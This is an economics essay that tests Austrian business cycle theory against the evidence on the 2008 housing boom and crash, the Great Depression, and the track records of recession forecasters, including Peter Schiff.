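A link between credit and slumps does not show whether central banks cause the credit. Grimm, Jordà and colleagues (2026) studied this question in *Loose Monetary Policy and Financial Instability*, using data on 18 advanced economies from 1870 to 2020. They estimated the natural rate from long-run trends in interest rates and inflation, subtracted it from the actual inflation-adjusted rate, and averaged the difference over five years. A negative average means policy was loose.

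In their data, a financial crisis begins in any three-year window about 10.5 percent of the time. If policy has been one percentage point too loose for five years, the risk is 2.2 percentage points higher five to seven years later and 3.2 points higher seven to nine years later. In the first few years after loose policy, the risk is, if anything, slightly lower. Credit and asset prices tend to surge between the loose policy and the crisis, which is consistent with loose policy feeding a boom that later collapses.

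A central bank may cut rates because it already sees trouble ahead, so low rates before a crisis don't show that the rates caused it. Grimm and colleagues therefore used countries that fix their currencies to another country's and have to follow its interest rates, whether or not those rates suit their own economies. Spain and Ireland were in a similar position inside the euro area in the 2000s, when the European Central Bank set rates that suited slower-growing Germany and France. Credit and house prices boomed in the countries for which the rate was too low. When the researchers used only rate changes that came from abroad, the estimated effect on crisis risk five to seven years ahead rose from 2.2 to 5.8 points. The method assumes that the foreign rate affects crisis risk only through the domestic rate. Nobody can verify this, but the result survived moderate departures from the assumption.

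The study by Grimm and colleagues is probably the best statistical evidence for part of Mises's argument, though it does not come from the Austrian school. Grimm and colleagues found that later crises were associated with the gap between the actual and the natural interest rate, but not with the level of rates. Mises took the distinction between actual and natural rates from Wicksell. *Betting the House* (2014), by three of the same economists, Jordà, Schularick and Taylor, had already linked loose money to booms in credit and house prices over 140 years.

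But the study does not test whether cheap credit lengthens production. Grimm and colleagues instead favour the explanation that investors who can't earn their usual returns on safe assets buy riskier ones, often with borrowed money. Loose policy predicted only the recessions that came with a financial crisis. Most of the postwar American recessions that Keeler studied came without one, so the finding helps the Austrian account of 1929 or 2008 but counts against Austrian theory as a general explanation of the business cycle.

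Where the credit goes also matters. Karsten Müller and Emil Verner assembled data on lending by industry in 117 countries since 1940. *Credit Expansion, Land Speculation, and Low-Interest-Rate Policy* (Hirano and Stiglitz, 2025) summarises their finding that lending to construction and real estate tends to come before slowdowns, while lending to manufacturing is associated with higher productivity. The real estate finding fits an Austrian account of the housing boom, but the manufacturing finding is harder to reconcile with the theory because Hayek expected the waste to be in factories and heavy machinery.

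Hirano and Stiglitz model a different mechanism, in which entrepreneurs can put borrowed money into productive equipment or land. Lower interest rates raise land prices, and the larger down payments use up income that would otherwise have bought equipment. Landowners feel richer for a while, but the economy grows more slowly afterwards. In this model, cheap credit can start a boom that does lasting harm by causing too little productive investment, even if nobody misreads the interest rate.

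### Did the Fed cause the housing boom?

The Fed cut its target for the federal funds rate from 6.5 percent at the start of 2001 to 1 percent in June 2003. It kept the rate there for a year, then raised it in 17 small steps to 5.25 percent by June 2006. The figures below are yearly averages and totals from the Fed, the mortgage company Freddie Mac and federal statistical agencies.

| Year | Federal funds rate (percent) | 30-year fixed mortgage rate (percent) | Homes started (millions) | Unemployment (percent) |
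|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2000 | 6.2 | 8.1 | 1.57 | 4.0 |
| 2001 | 3.9 | 7.0 | 1.60 | 4.7 |
| 2002 | 1.7 | 6.5 | 1.70 | 5.8 |
| 2003 | 1.1 | 5.8 | 1.85 | 6.0 |
| 2004 | 1.3 | 5.8 | 1.96 | 5.5 |
| 2005 | 3.2 | 5.9 | 2.07 | 5.1 |
| 2006 | 5.0 | 6.4 | 1.80 | 4.6 |
| 2007 | 5.0 | 6.3 | 1.36 | 4.6 |
| 2008 | 1.9 | 6.0 | 0.91 | 5.8 |
| 2009 | 0.2 | 5.0 | 0.55 | 9.3 |

National house prices rose about 85 percent from the start of 2000 to their peak in 2006, then fell roughly 27 percent by early 2012. Mortgage debt doubled from about $5.3 trillion in 2001 to $10.5 trillion in 2007.

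To an Austrian, this looks like the mining example from the theory with houses in place of mines. While credit was cheap, builders put up an enormous number of houses, which are durable and which buyers finance over decades. Building collapsed once rates returned to normal. In *Austrian Business Cycle Theory and the Global Financial Crisis*, Tempelman (2010), an investment analyst who described himself as a mainstream economist, called the theory a legitimate candidate for "the most authoritative explanation" of the crisis. Cochran, in *Capital in Disequilibrium*, quotes Mario Rizzo, an economist at New York University, blaming the Fed for keeping rates too low from about the middle of 2002 to the third quarter of 2006. The end date is odd because the federal funds rate was above 5 percent by then, which would be too low only if the natural rate was even higher.

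John Taylor of Stanford University reached a similar conclusion without any Austrian theory. In 1993 he had proposed a rule of thumb for setting central banks' interest rates. The rate should equal 2 percent plus inflation, plus half of the amount by which inflation exceeds 2 percent, plus half of the percentage by which output exceeds the economy's normal capacity, with shortfalls subtracted. With inflation at 2.5 percent and output 1 percent below capacity, the rule gives a rate of 4.25 percent. In August 2007 Taylor argued that the Fed had kept rates well below his rule from 2002 to 2005. He estimated that builders would have started far fewer homes if the Fed had followed it.

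Taylor called this "too low for too long", and many economists agreed. Tempelman reports two surveys from early 2010, soon after Ben Bernanke, then Fed chairman, had replied to Taylor in a speech. Among business and Wall Street economists, 42 agreed with Taylor and 12 with Bernanke. Academic specialists in monetary economics split almost evenly, 13 to 14.

Bernanke first disputed the inflation figure. Policy works with a delay, so he thought the rule should use the inflation that officials expected at the time, which was lower than the inflation that followed. This choice has a large effect on the recommended rate, which drops from 4.25 to 2.75 percent if inflation in the example above is 1.5 percent instead of 2.5.

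His second argument is harder to answer. He compared 20 industrial countries and found that loose monetary policy, as measured by Taylor's rule, explained only about 5 percent of the differences in house price growth, while inflows of foreign capital explained about 31 percent. This supported his 2005 idea of a "global saving glut". China, other Asian economies and the oil exporters were saving far more than they invested at home, and much of the surplus went into American bonds. That pushed down long-term interest rates, which the Fed does not set.

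The saving glut is central to judging the Austrian account. If foreigners really were saving more, the natural rate had fallen, and low interest rates accurately reflected how much saving was available to builders. An Austrian can reply that much of the foreign money came from central banks that wanted to hold down their currencies and bought dollars partly with money they had created. Such purchases are not obviously saving in Mises's sense. But this reply shifts some of the blame from American to Chinese policymakers, and it makes the natural rate even harder to estimate.

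Tempelman concedes a related difficulty. Mortgage rates follow the yield on ten-year Treasury bonds more closely than they follow the federal funds rate, and neither mortgage rates nor bond yields fell nearly as far as the Fed's rate. The table shows that the federal funds rate fell by about five percentage points between 2000 and 2003, while the fixed mortgage rate fell by a little over two. Tempelman still found the timing remarkable, since the boom in Las Vegas took off in the spring of 2003, when the Fed's rate was close to its lowest.

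*Can Cheap Credit Explain the Housing Boom?* (2010), by Edward Glaeser, Joshua Gottlieb and Joseph Gyourko, estimated that lower interest rates explained only about a fifth of the rise in real house prices between 1996 and 2006. The standard calculation, in which buyers pay more for a house because the loan costs less, gives a large effect because it treats low rates as permanent. The paper's estimate is smaller because it takes into account that sensible buyers know rates may rise again before they sell, that those who buy when rates are high know they can refinance later, and that builders respond to higher prices by building more houses.

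Their study also dates the start of the boom to well before the Fed's cuts, which is a problem for anyone who dates it from 2001. The study is less damaging to Austrian theory in one respect, because the theory is about what gets built, and where land is plentiful, cheap credit may lead to many more houses without much rise in price. Tempelman cites a study by Marek Jarociński and Frank Smets (2008), who found that easy monetary policy had significant effects on housing investment as well as house prices, and contributed to the boom of 2004 and 2005.

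A fifth of the price rise is significant, but most of the rise had other causes. Lenders offered loans with little or no down payment, with interest-only payments, or without checking the borrower's income. Banks then sold many of these loans to private firms that packaged them into bonds, known as private-label securities because no government-sponsored company guaranteed them. The gap between rates on such mortgages and the yield on ten-year Treasury bonds narrowed sharply in the summer of 2003 and stayed narrow.

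*Testing Business Cycle Theories* (Li 2024) compares American cities to see what this lending did. Private lenders had a reason to favour cities whose export industries were growing, because borrowers there could expect higher incomes and their houses would sell for more if they defaulted. The government-sponsored companies could not adjust their mortgage rates to local conditions. In the favoured cities, jobs related to housing rose by 0.44 percent of the working-age population from 2000 to 2006, compared with 0.16 percent elsewhere. They then fell by 0.40 percent, compared with 0.21 percent elsewhere. The two groups showed no such difference in the 1990s.

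Li concluded that lending drove the boom and that speculation grew out of it. This is consistent with the Austrian view that credit comes first, but the study's design cannot show why credit expanded nationwide. Li lists new ways of packaging loans, the saving glut, looser regulation and political pressure as possible causes. Glaeser and his co-authors were also more sceptical about the role of lending standards. They found no convincing evidence that easier approval or smaller down payments explained most of the price rise, but they thought the data were too poor to settle the matter.

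Some Austrian economists accept that low interest rates alone do not explain the housing boom. *The Financial Crisis in the United States*, a chapter in the *Oxford Handbook of Austrian Economics*, describes the theory as "necessary but not sufficient". In this account, low rates encouraged long-term borrowing in general, and housing policy, especially through the government-sponsored companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, steered it into houses. This claim is more plausible than Rizzo's but less useful for forecasting, because someone who knew only that the Fed had set rates too low could not have predicted which industry would overbuild.

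### From the housing bust to the recession

Even if cheap credit caused the whole housing boom, that would not by itself explain how a fall in house building became the worst recession since the 1930s. The timing is a serious problem for the simplest Austrian account. Housing starts fell from an annual rate of about 2.3 million in January 2006 to about 1 million in April 2008, but unemployment rose only from 4.7 to 5.0 percent, as the economist Scott Sumner has often pointed out. Most of the workers who left house building and related trades in those two years seem to have found other work, much as Krugman's critique of the "hangover theory" would lead one to expect. Unemployment then doubled in a year and a half, after most of the fall in building had happened.

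Li's comparison of cities supports the same conclusion. The favoured cities had a larger housing boom and lost more housing jobs in the bust, but their total employment fell by about 5.5 percent from 2007 to 2010, compared with 5.6 percent in the other cities. If the size of the slump depended on the amount of malinvestment, total employment should have fallen most in the cities that had overbuilt most.

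A financial panic fits the timing better. Gary Gorton, an economist at Yale University, described the events of 2007 and 2008 as a bank run in a new form. Money market funds, companies and other banks took the place of the depositors who had queued for cash in the nineteenth century. They had been making very short loans against mortgage bonds, and when they began to doubt the bonds, they demanded more collateral or refused to renew the loans. Investment banks had to sell assets quickly, which pushed prices down and spread the doubt further. Lehman Brothers failed on September 15, 2008. The next day, a large money market fund that had lent to it could not repay its investors in full. Lenders then cut off credit even to sound businesses that had nothing to do with housing.

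Bernanke returned to the question in 2018, after leaving the Fed. He compared measures of the panic with measures of household debt and house prices, and found that the panic measures predicted the month-by-month collapse in output and employment much better. He had managed the response to the panic and may have been inclined to emphasize it, but his finding is consistent with the unemployment figures.

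Bad mortgages gave people a reason to panic in 2008, so Garrison's comparison with an earthquake and the fires that follow, which Tempelman also uses, fits fairly well. But the comparison gives the Austrian theory a smaller role than many of its followers claimed. Loose policy probably added to a credit boom that had several other causes, and the boom left the financial system fragile. The theory of malinvestment does little to explain why so many people in industries outside housing lost their jobs.

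### Did Austrian ideas make the crisis worse?

Critics have also argued that Austrian or similar ideas helped cause the crisis or made it deeper. They point to the light regulation of lenders under Alan Greenspan, who chaired the Fed from 1987 to 2006, and to hostility towards rescues and the Fed's fear of inflation in 2008.

The accusation about regulation is based on a real failure. In 1994 Congress gave the Fed the power to ban abusive practices by all mortgage lenders, but the Fed made very little use of it under Greenspan. In October 2008 he told a congressional committee that he had found a flaw in his view of how the world works. He had trusted banks to protect their own shareholders, and they had not. The official Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission later blamed a widespread belief that markets correct themselves, and named Greenspan as one of the people who championed it.

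As a young man, Greenspan belonged to the circle of the novelist Ayn Rand, who admired Mises, and in 1966 he published an essay defending the gold standard. In 2000 he told Congress that he had once attended one of Mises's seminars and that much of what the Austrian school taught was still right.

That shows he knew Austrian theory and had some sympathy for it, but not that it guided his decisions. He cut interest rates sharply after the stock market fell, which is what Austrians most object to, and they became his harshest critics. His trust in bankers likely had other sources as well, since many economists at American universities believed that financial markets priced risk well. Lawrence White, an economist at George Mason University, argued in 2008 that deregulation was not to blame at all, and pointed to the Fed's cheap credit and to government pressure for riskier mortgages.

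Austrians who defend free banking add that their proposal does not include a state safety net for banks. *The Roaring Twenties and Austrian Business Cycle Theory* (White 2009) explains that Mises wanted to do without a central bank. Each bank would issue its own notes, redeemable in gold, and its rivals' demands for gold would limit its lending. American banks in 2005 had insured deposits and good reason to expect government help. Removing rules while keeping these guarantees is a different policy from removing both. The distinction is fair, but it means judging the school by a system that no modern economy uses.

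The evidence of Austrian influence on the rescues is clearer in Congress than in the agencies that made the decisions. The House voted down the government's $700 billion rescue plan by 228 to 205 on September 29, 2008. Ron Paul gave Austrian reasons for voting against it, but 95 Democrats who had no interest in Mises also voted against it, many because voters were furious about saving Wall Street. Congress passed a revised plan four days later, so the direct harm from the delay was probably small.

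Lehman's failure did far more damage. Bernanke and Henry Paulson, the Treasury secretary, have said that the Fed could not legally save the firm because it lacked good collateral. Laurence Ball, an economist at Johns Hopkins University, disputed this in *The Fed and Lehman Brothers* (2018). He concluded that Lehman had enough collateral for a loan and that Paulson and others chose to let it fail, partly because they had been heavily criticized for rescuing another investment bank, Bear Stearns. Some of that criticism came from the fear that rescuing reckless firms encourages more recklessness. Economists of nearly every kind share this worry, which is much older than the Austrian school.

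The Fed's fear of inflation may have done more harm than its critics noticed at the time. CPI inflation reached 5.6 percent in July 2008, mainly because of oil and food prices. On September 16, the day after Lehman failed, the Fed's policy committee voted unanimously to leave the federal funds rate at 2 percent, and in its statement it gave equal weight to the risks of inflation and weak growth. It did not cut the rate until October 8. Sumner and Robert Hetzel, a longtime economist at one of the Fed's regional banks, have argued that policy in those months was far too tight and turned a mild recession into a severe one.

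The committee's members remembered the inflation of the 1970s and worried that the public would lose confidence in the Fed's commitment to stable prices. The European Central Bank had raised its rate in July for similar reasons. Inflation targeting, a mainstream idea, is enough to explain both decisions, and nothing in the committee's published discussions suggests that its members were following Mises or Hayek.

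Critics have a stronger case that the school's advice would have made the recession worse if the government had taken it. *The Financial Crisis in the United States* rules out both expansionary monetary policy and extra government spending once the bust has begun. If the panic caused most of the damage, refusing to supply the money that frightened people wanted to hold would have deepened the slump. The Fed supplied that money from October 2008, so the school's ideas can be wrong about how to handle a panic without having caused this one.

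### Hayek, Robbins and the 1930s

The accusation about 2008 is persuasive in large part because of an older one about the Great Depression. In a 1998 interview, Milton Friedman said that Austrian business cycle theory had done the world a great deal of harm. He said that Hayek and Lionel Robbins, in London at the start of the Depression, had told people to "let the bottom drop out of the world". Brad DeLong and others have used "liquidationism" to mean the belief that a slump is healthy because it clears away bad investments, and that governments should not interfere.

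The boom before the Depression fits the Austrian theory in some ways. According to White's chapter, the output of producers' goods rose by 22 percent between 1925 and 1929 and that of consumers' goods by only 7 percent, while wholesale prices hardly moved. Yields on corporate bonds fell from 1923 to 1928. The Fed's decision to ease policy in 1927, which its critics emphasize, was followed by only a small increase in money growth. The money supply grew by about 6.5 percent a year in the eighteen months after June 1927, compared with about 6 percent a year before.

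By 1933 real GDP was 26.5 percent below its 1929 level, and industrial production had fallen by 47 percent. The money supply shrank by about a third as thousands of banks failed, and the Fed did little to stop it. Friedman blamed the Depression chiefly on that contraction. If Austrian economists had persuaded the Fed not to intervene, they would bear heavy responsibility for the slump.

White examined the accusation in *Did Hayek and Robbins Deepen the Great Depression?* (2008) and rejected most of it. He first noted that Hayek's theory called for monetary policy to keep total spending stable. If people hoarded money and spending fell, the central bank should create more money to make up the difference. A central bank that followed this rule in 1930 would therefore have fought the contraction.

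White then looked for Austrian influence on U.S. policy and found almost none. *Prices and Production* appeared in 1931, two years into the slump, and Fed officials were following the "real bills" doctrine, an old banking idea that Mises and Hayek both rejected. It holds that a central bank should supply money only by lending against short-term business loans that finance actual goods. When trade shrinks, businesses offer fewer such loans, so under the doctrine the central bank should let the money supply shrink as well. The most famous liquidationist in Washington was the Treasury secretary, Andrew Mellon, and most of what people know about his views comes from President Herbert Hoover's memoirs. Hoover quoted Mellon's advice to "liquidate labor, liquidate stocks, liquidate the farmers" in order to explain that he had refused to take it.

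The defence is convincing about influence, at least in the United States, but less convincing about what Hayek and Robbins recommended. White concedes that neither called for the Fed to expand the money supply in the early 1930s, even though Hayek's rule required it. Both argued against attempts to revive the economy with easy money, while Keynes was calling for them in the same newspapers. The defence also does not cover Rothbard, another Austrian, who praised Mellon's advice in *America's Great Depression* (1963) and complained that Hoover had ignored it. Rothbard wanted the government to let prices and wages fall and weak banks fail as quickly as possible.

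Hayek eventually gave up the position. In 1975 he said that the deflation of the 1930s had been worse than the original boom had made necessary. He said he had argued differently at the time because he hoped a short fall in prices would break wage rigidity. He no longer thought this practical and wanted central banks to prevent such a contraction.

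## Forecasts of the 2008 crash, and the calls before and after it

Many followers of the Austrian school think the crash of 2008 proved them right. *How the Housing Crisis Vindicated the Austrian School of Economics* (2018), an article published by the libertarian foundation FEE, claims that only one group of economists really understood what was happening. Several Austrians did warn of a housing bust in print years before it happened. How much credit they deserve depends on exactly what they forecast and how often members of the school gave similar warnings that proved wrong.

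### Warnings about housing, 2002 to 2007

Ron Paul warned Congress in July 2002 and again in September 2003 that "like all artificially created bubbles, the boom in housing prices cannot last forever." He blamed the privileges that Congress had granted to Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, which let them attract money that would have gone elsewhere in a free market. He expected that when prices fell, homeowners would lose their equity and holders of mortgage debt would also lose money. He did not say when this would happen or mention a recession or a banking panic. His argument also does not depend on the Austrian theory of booms, since anyone who thinks that subsidies distort markets could have made it.

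Robert Blumen made a similar case in Mises Daily a month before Paul's first warning. According to Mises Wiki's *Austrian predictions/Housing bubble*, a list kept by admirers of the school, he described the risk that Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac posed to the financial system and predicted a bailout. The forecast was quite specific, and it proved right six years later, when the government took control of both companies in September 2008.

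Mark Thornton, an economist at the Mises Institute, based his forecast more directly on interest rates. In June 2004 he wrote that the higher rates the Fed was signalling "should trigger a reversal in the housing market". He added that taxpayers might have to rescue the banks and mortgage companies that had encouraged careless lending. The Fed began raising rates that month, but house prices kept rising for about two more years. In June 2006, close to the peak, Thornton described the likely consequences in more detail, including job losses, foreclosures, bailouts and a long recession.

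Other writers on the list also did well. Stefan Karlsson argued in November 2004 that the next crisis would be worse than the mild recession of 2001, because it would be the same crisis postponed. In July 2005 Doug French saw the Las Vegas condominium craze as a sign that the bust was close. National housing starts began to fall about six months later.

The list is less impressive than its length suggests. Of its nearly 80 items by 29 authors, 18 are by Peter Schiff. At least five items on the list date from 2008 or 2009, after the recession had begun, and one of those is a blogger's list of pundits who had been wrong. The list also includes two articles by William Anderson, "The Party is Over" from February 2001 and "The Party is Over – Again" from August 2007.

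William White, who ran the economics department of the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves the world's central banks, was the most senior official to give a warning of this kind. He took the Austrian theory of booms seriously, though he was not a member of the school. In August 2003 he and his colleague Claudio Borio told central bankers at the Fed's annual conference in Jackson Hole that dangerous credit booms could develop while inflation stayed low. They argued that central banks should sometimes raise interest rates to restrain such booms. In a 2006 paper, *Is Price Stability Enough?*, White drew on the Austrians to argue that stable consumer prices were no guarantee against a serious slump. He described how the danger would build up but did not forecast when it would end in a crash.

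### What Schiff got right and wrong

Schiff became the best known of these forecasters because he made his case on television, against opponents who laughed at him. In May 2006 he told Fox News that the housing market was a bubble that would soon burst. In August he compared the American economy to the Titanic and said he saw "a real financial crisis coming". His book *Crash Proof*, published in February 2007, predicted that Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac would fail and that the US financial sector would collapse. He thought Americans had saved too little, borrowed too much from abroad and treated rising house prices as a substitute for saving.

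A video called "Peter Schiff Was Right" spread widely after the crash. In January 2009 Shedlock, the blogger who expected deflation, replied with a post called *Peter Schiff Was Wrong*. He accepted that Schiff had been right about American shares but listed twelve things Schiff had got wrong, including the dollar, interest rates and China. The table compares Schiff's main forecasts and advice with the events of 2008.

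| Schiff's forecast or advice | What happened in 2008 |
|---|---|
| US house prices will fall | They fell throughout the year |
| Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac will fail | The government took control of both in September |
| US shares will crash | The S&P 500, an index of large American companies, fell 38.5 percent |
| The dollar will collapse | It rose against most currencies from the summer |
| Avoid US Treasury bonds | They had one of their best years, as the ten-year yield fell from about 4 percent to just over 2 |
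| Other economies can do without American buyers | Most rich countries went into recession, and Chinese factories cut output |
| Buy foreign shares | Shares in rich countries outside North America fell about 45 percent in dollars |
| Buy commodities | They fell by about a third, though gold rose slightly |

The forecasts in the first three rows follow from an account of a credit boom, but the rest depend on a separate belief that foreigners would stop lending to the United States because it saved so little. When the panic came, foreigners lent more. Banks and companies around the world needed dollars to repay their dollar debts, and frightened investors wanted the safest bonds they could find.

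Schiff's belief that the rest of the world would escape, which investors called "decoupling", also fits poorly with Austrian theory. Shedlock pointed out much of China's boom depended on exports. If cheap credit led Americans to buy too much, it also led Chinese firms to build too many factories to supply them. An Austrian could have expected those factories to suffer as badly as American builders did.

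Shedlock's evidence about Schiff's clients is weaker. He described one investor whose $70,000 had shrunk to $27,000 and said others had reported losses of 40 to 70 percent. People who have lost heavily are more likely to complain to a blogger, so these cases are poor evidence about the average client. Shedlock also worked for a rival firm, Sitka Pacific, and used the same post to advertise its results. His own forecast was also too gloomy. He expected the S&P 500 to bottom at around 450 to 600, but it never closed below 676 and had more than doubled from that level by the end of 2012.

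Schiff replied in *Mish Shedlock Exposed* (about 2012) that *Crash Proof* had warned readers that foreign shares would probably fall along with American ones, and had told them to keep cash to buy after the fall. He said the account Shedlock displayed was one of more than 15,000 and held mostly mining companies and Australian utilities. He added that the rules for brokers prevented him from publishing his clients' average returns.

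Schiff then compared returns from January 2009 to September 2012. An investor who put $100,000 into Sitka's strategies would have gained $9,600, while the same amount in the shares held in the account Shedlock had criticised would have gained $116,100. But the comparison starts just after those shares had crashed. The account had shown a 49 percent loss, and an investor who gained 116 percent after such a loss would have ended up only about 10 percent ahead. Schiff also calculated a return of about 19.5 percent a year on the same shares since 2005, but the totals he gives work out to about 14 percent.

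His choice of end date also helped him. He noted that the Australian dollar, one of his favourite currencies, had risen from about 65 US cents in October 2008 to $1.10 in 2011. By the end of 2015 it had fallen to about 73 cents, lower than when *Crash Proof* came out.

Schiff's reply shows that patient investors could recover their losses, and that Shedlock's advice was poor for anyone who wanted to buy in 2009. It does not support Schiff's forecast that the dollar would collapse, which he repeated after the crash in a talk at the International Finance Corporation, part of the World Bank. Ryan Hahn reported in *Does lightning strike twice?* that Schiff thought the dollar would very likely lose its place as the world's reserve currency, "soon and very suddenly". Hahn asked where investors who wanted safety would go instead, and Schiff had no answer. The dollar made up about 62 percent of the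 reserves that central banks disclosed at the end of 2009, and about 59 percent at the end of 2020. Schiff's forecasts of hyperinflation from the same years also failed.

### Who else saw it coming?

Dirk Bezemer, an economist at the University of Groningen, searched for people who had predicted the crisis. Among thousands of commentators, some would be right by luck, so he set four conditions. Forecasters had to have explained their reasoning, linked the fall in house prices to a recession, made the prediction publicly themselves, and given some indication of timing. In *No One Saw This Coming*, Bezemer (2009) found twelve people who qualified, and he describes two of them, Schiff and Kurt Richebächer, as followers of the Austrian school.

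Richebächer, a former chief economist of Dresdner Bank, wrote an investment newsletter. In September 2001 he described the housing boom as a new bubble, financed by the same loose money that had driven up technology shares. He predicted that it would burst "in the foreseeable future" and cause a long, deep recession. In August 2006 he called a recession inevitable and said that cutting interest rates would not revive spending as it had in earlier slumps. His argument was Austrian in that he contrasted wealth created by cheap credit with wealth created by saving and investment. His friend Paul Volcker, a former Fed chairman, once said that the challenge for central bankers was to prove Richebächer wrong. Richebächer died in August 2007, just as the crisis was starting.

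The other ten used various methods. Wynne Godley, a British economist working in New York State, kept accounts of what households, firms, the government and foreigners earned, spent and owed. One group can spend more than it earns only if another spends less than it earns and lends it the difference. Godley saw that American growth depended on households borrowing more each year, so even a slower rise in debt would cut spending. In April 2007 he and his colleagues predicted that growth would fall almost to zero sometime before the end of 2008, while the Congressional Budget Office expected it to average 2.85 percent over the next few years.

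Dean Baker, who ran a think tank in Washington, argued that rising house prices had encouraged Americans to spend and that falling prices would make them stop. Fred Harrison, a British writer, relied on a cycle in land prices that he believed lasted about 18 years. Robert Shiller of Yale University compared house prices with their long history and stressed buyers' psychology.

Bezemer argues that the twelve shared an "accounting" view of the economy, paying close attention to debt and to the difference between financial wealth and real assets. But by his own description, only three of them (Godley, Michael Hudson and Steve Keen) presented explicit accounting models. He also chose people because their forecasts had come true and then looked for what they had in common. To judge whether the accounting approach works, he would also need to know how often its users had predicted recessions that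 never came.

At least one of the forecasts Bezemer counted as a success was a false alarm. Keen warned in December 2006 that Australia would soon be in recession and might be in one already. Bezemer counted the warning because official forecasters in 2009 expected the Australian economy to shrink. The economy grew that year, and Australia had no recession until the pandemic of 2020.

Bezemer's list shows that people could foresee the crash without Austrian theory, so a correct forecast is weak evidence that the theory explains the crash. The list does not measure how many Austrians saw the crash coming. Thornton's 2006 paper might well have met Bezemer's conditions. Borio did not qualify because he had given no timing, and Paul's 2002 warning would have failed for the same reason.

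### How often mainstream forecasters predict recessions

Most professional forecasters missed the crash, as they do almost every recession. Loungani (2000), in *The Arcane Art of Predicting Recessions*, found that private forecasters had predicted only two of the 60 recessions of the 1990s a year in advance. He called their record of failure "virtually unblemished". Hites Ahir and Loungani later looked at 62 cases of a country going into recession in 2008 or 2009, and reported in *There Will Be Growth in the Spring* that forecasters had predicted none of them by September of the year before.

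*How Well Do Economists Forecast Recessions?* (An, Jalles and Loungani, 2018), a study for the International Monetary Fund (IMF), gives the fullest count. It covers 63 countries from 1992 to 2014 and treats any year in which output fell as a recession. There were 153 such years, about 12 percent of the total. For each country, it uses the average forecast of private economists.

| | Recession forecast | No recession forecast |
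|---|---|---|
| Recession followed | 5 | 148 |
| No recession followed | 8 | 1,145 |

These forecasts date from April of the year before. By October of the recession year, forecasters had recognised 118 of the 153 recessions. The IMF's own forecasts were no better. BNN Bloomberg (2019) quotes the economist Andrew Brigden, who found that since 1988 the IMF had never predicted a recession in a developed economy more than a few months ahead.

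Loungani and his co-authors offer several explanations for why forecasters miss recessions. Forecasters may lack good enough data or models, and some recessions follow events that nobody could foresee. Forecasters may also fear that a false alarm will hurt their careers more than a correct warning would help. Loungani quotes Gary Shilling, a private forecaster, as saying that "whistle-blowers are unemployable". But the IMF study found that forecasters also miss strong booms, when a bold forecast would please their clients. That suggests fear for their careers is only part of the problem.

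An and colleagues also found that forecasters usually noticed trouble and lowered their forecasts, but too slowly and in steps that were much too small, even though they had enough information to change their minds. In April of the year before a recession, they typically expected growth of about 3 percent.

### Crashes that came late or not at all

The mainstream forecasters in the IMF study raised only eight false alarms in 1,153 years without a recession. Nobody has made a similar count for Austrian forecasters, but some of their misses are easy to find, even among predictions their admirers list as successes.

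Mises Wiki's *Austrian predictions* credits Rothbard with predicting the crisis among American savings and loan associations, the "thrifts" that financed most mortgages. In 1982 he wrote that thrifts were paying depositors high interest while earning low rates on old mortgages, and that more and more of them would fail. More than a thousand did fail between 1986 and 1995. But in the same passage he said that the bond market was "already on the way to collapse", that the stock market was in increasingly poor shape and that a deeper depression was coming. The recession ended in November 1982. Share prices had begun one of their longest rises that August and roughly tripled in five years. Bond prices also rose sharply, as the ten-year Treasury yield fell from about 14 percent to about 7 percent by 1986.

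The warnings about technology shares in the late 1990s were better, though their timing varied widely. Christopher Mayer predicted a bust on March 30, 2000, less than three weeks after the Nasdaq index of mostly technology companies had peaked. Sean Corrigan had pointed to a massive bubble in October 1999. The index nearly doubled over the next five months but eventually fell to less than half its October level. The wiki also lists *The Trouble with Prosperity*, a 1996 book by the financial writer James Grant, published when the S&P 500 was at about 670. The S&P 500 did not close that low in either the technology crash or the crash of 2008.

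There is even less evidence that the school foresaw the Great Depression. According to the wiki, Mises told colleagues in 1924 that Creditanstalt, a large Austrian bank, would eventually fail. It failed in 1931, but a private remark that gave no date for one bank's failure is not a forecast of a worldwide depression. The wiki also quotes Mises's 1928 criticism of Irving Fisher, but the quoted sentence is about errors from using price indexes and does not mention a crash. The entry on Hayek says that he predicted the collapse of the American boom in several articles in early 1929, but it is marked "citation needed". Hansjörg Klausinger, who edited Hayek's writings on business cycles, found no text in which Hayek predicted the American crash as a specific event.

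The wiki begins with a disclaimer that Austrian economists predict as historians, using judgement about a particular case, and not as economists, because economic theory only shows what follows if other things stay the same. This distinction is reasonable and in line with Boettke's view of what economics is for, but it means that Thornton's good forecast for housing cannot count in the theory's favour if Rothbard's bad forecast for bonds does not count against it.

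Warnings of another crash began soon after 2008. Schiff's next major book, *The Real Crash* (2012), argued that the worst was still to come. When share prices fell sharply in August 2015, Murphy wrote that people who knew Mises's work "have been warning for years" that the Fed was preparing another crash. The economist David Henderson replied on Econlib (2015) that a warning is not very useful if the price rises for years and then falls to a level well above where it started. The S&P 500 had risen from about 1,104 at the end of February 2010 to about 1,890 when he wrote. One reader noted that Murphy had published a similar column in August 2011, and that the market had risen about 60 percent since then.

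Henderson's test gives mixed results for the housing forecasts. National house prices later fell below their level of June 2004, when Thornton gave his warning. They fell back to their level of July 2002, when Paul first gave his, only when adjusted for inflation.

Murphy's supporters replied that he had not named a date. They understood him to mean that share prices depended on the Fed's bond purchases and would fall once the Fed withdrew its support. Murphy agreed that this was close to his position. Roger Koppl, an Austrian-school economist, added that the theory describes what happens if credit expands and other things stay equal, so a single episode cannot refute it. Henderson accepted that, but said a single crash could not confirm it either.

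The version of the forecast that Murphy accepted is easier to test. The Fed raised its interest rate nine times between December 2015 and December 2018 and began to reduce its bond holdings in 2017. The S&P 500 fell by almost 20 percent in late 2018, which fits the warning, but recovered by the following April. An Austrian economist could argue that the Fed backed down, since it stopped raising rates and then cut them in 2019. The recession that began in February 2020 resulted from a pandemic. The S&P 500's lowest close that March was 2,237, still well above its level when Murphy claimed that the warnings had come true.

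### Why a correct extreme forecast can be a bad sign

Denrell and Fang (2010) argued in *Predicting the Next Big Thing* that a correct forecast of an extreme event may be a sign of poor judgement. It can therefore be a mistake to treat people who predicted a crash as experts on what will happen next, as journalists do. The argument assumes that extreme events are rare and that the signs of them are unreliable. A careful forecaster who sees an alarming sign changes the forecast only a little, because such signs have often meant nothing, while one who overreacts predicts disaster. Most extreme forecasts, including most of the correct ones, therefore come from people who overreact.

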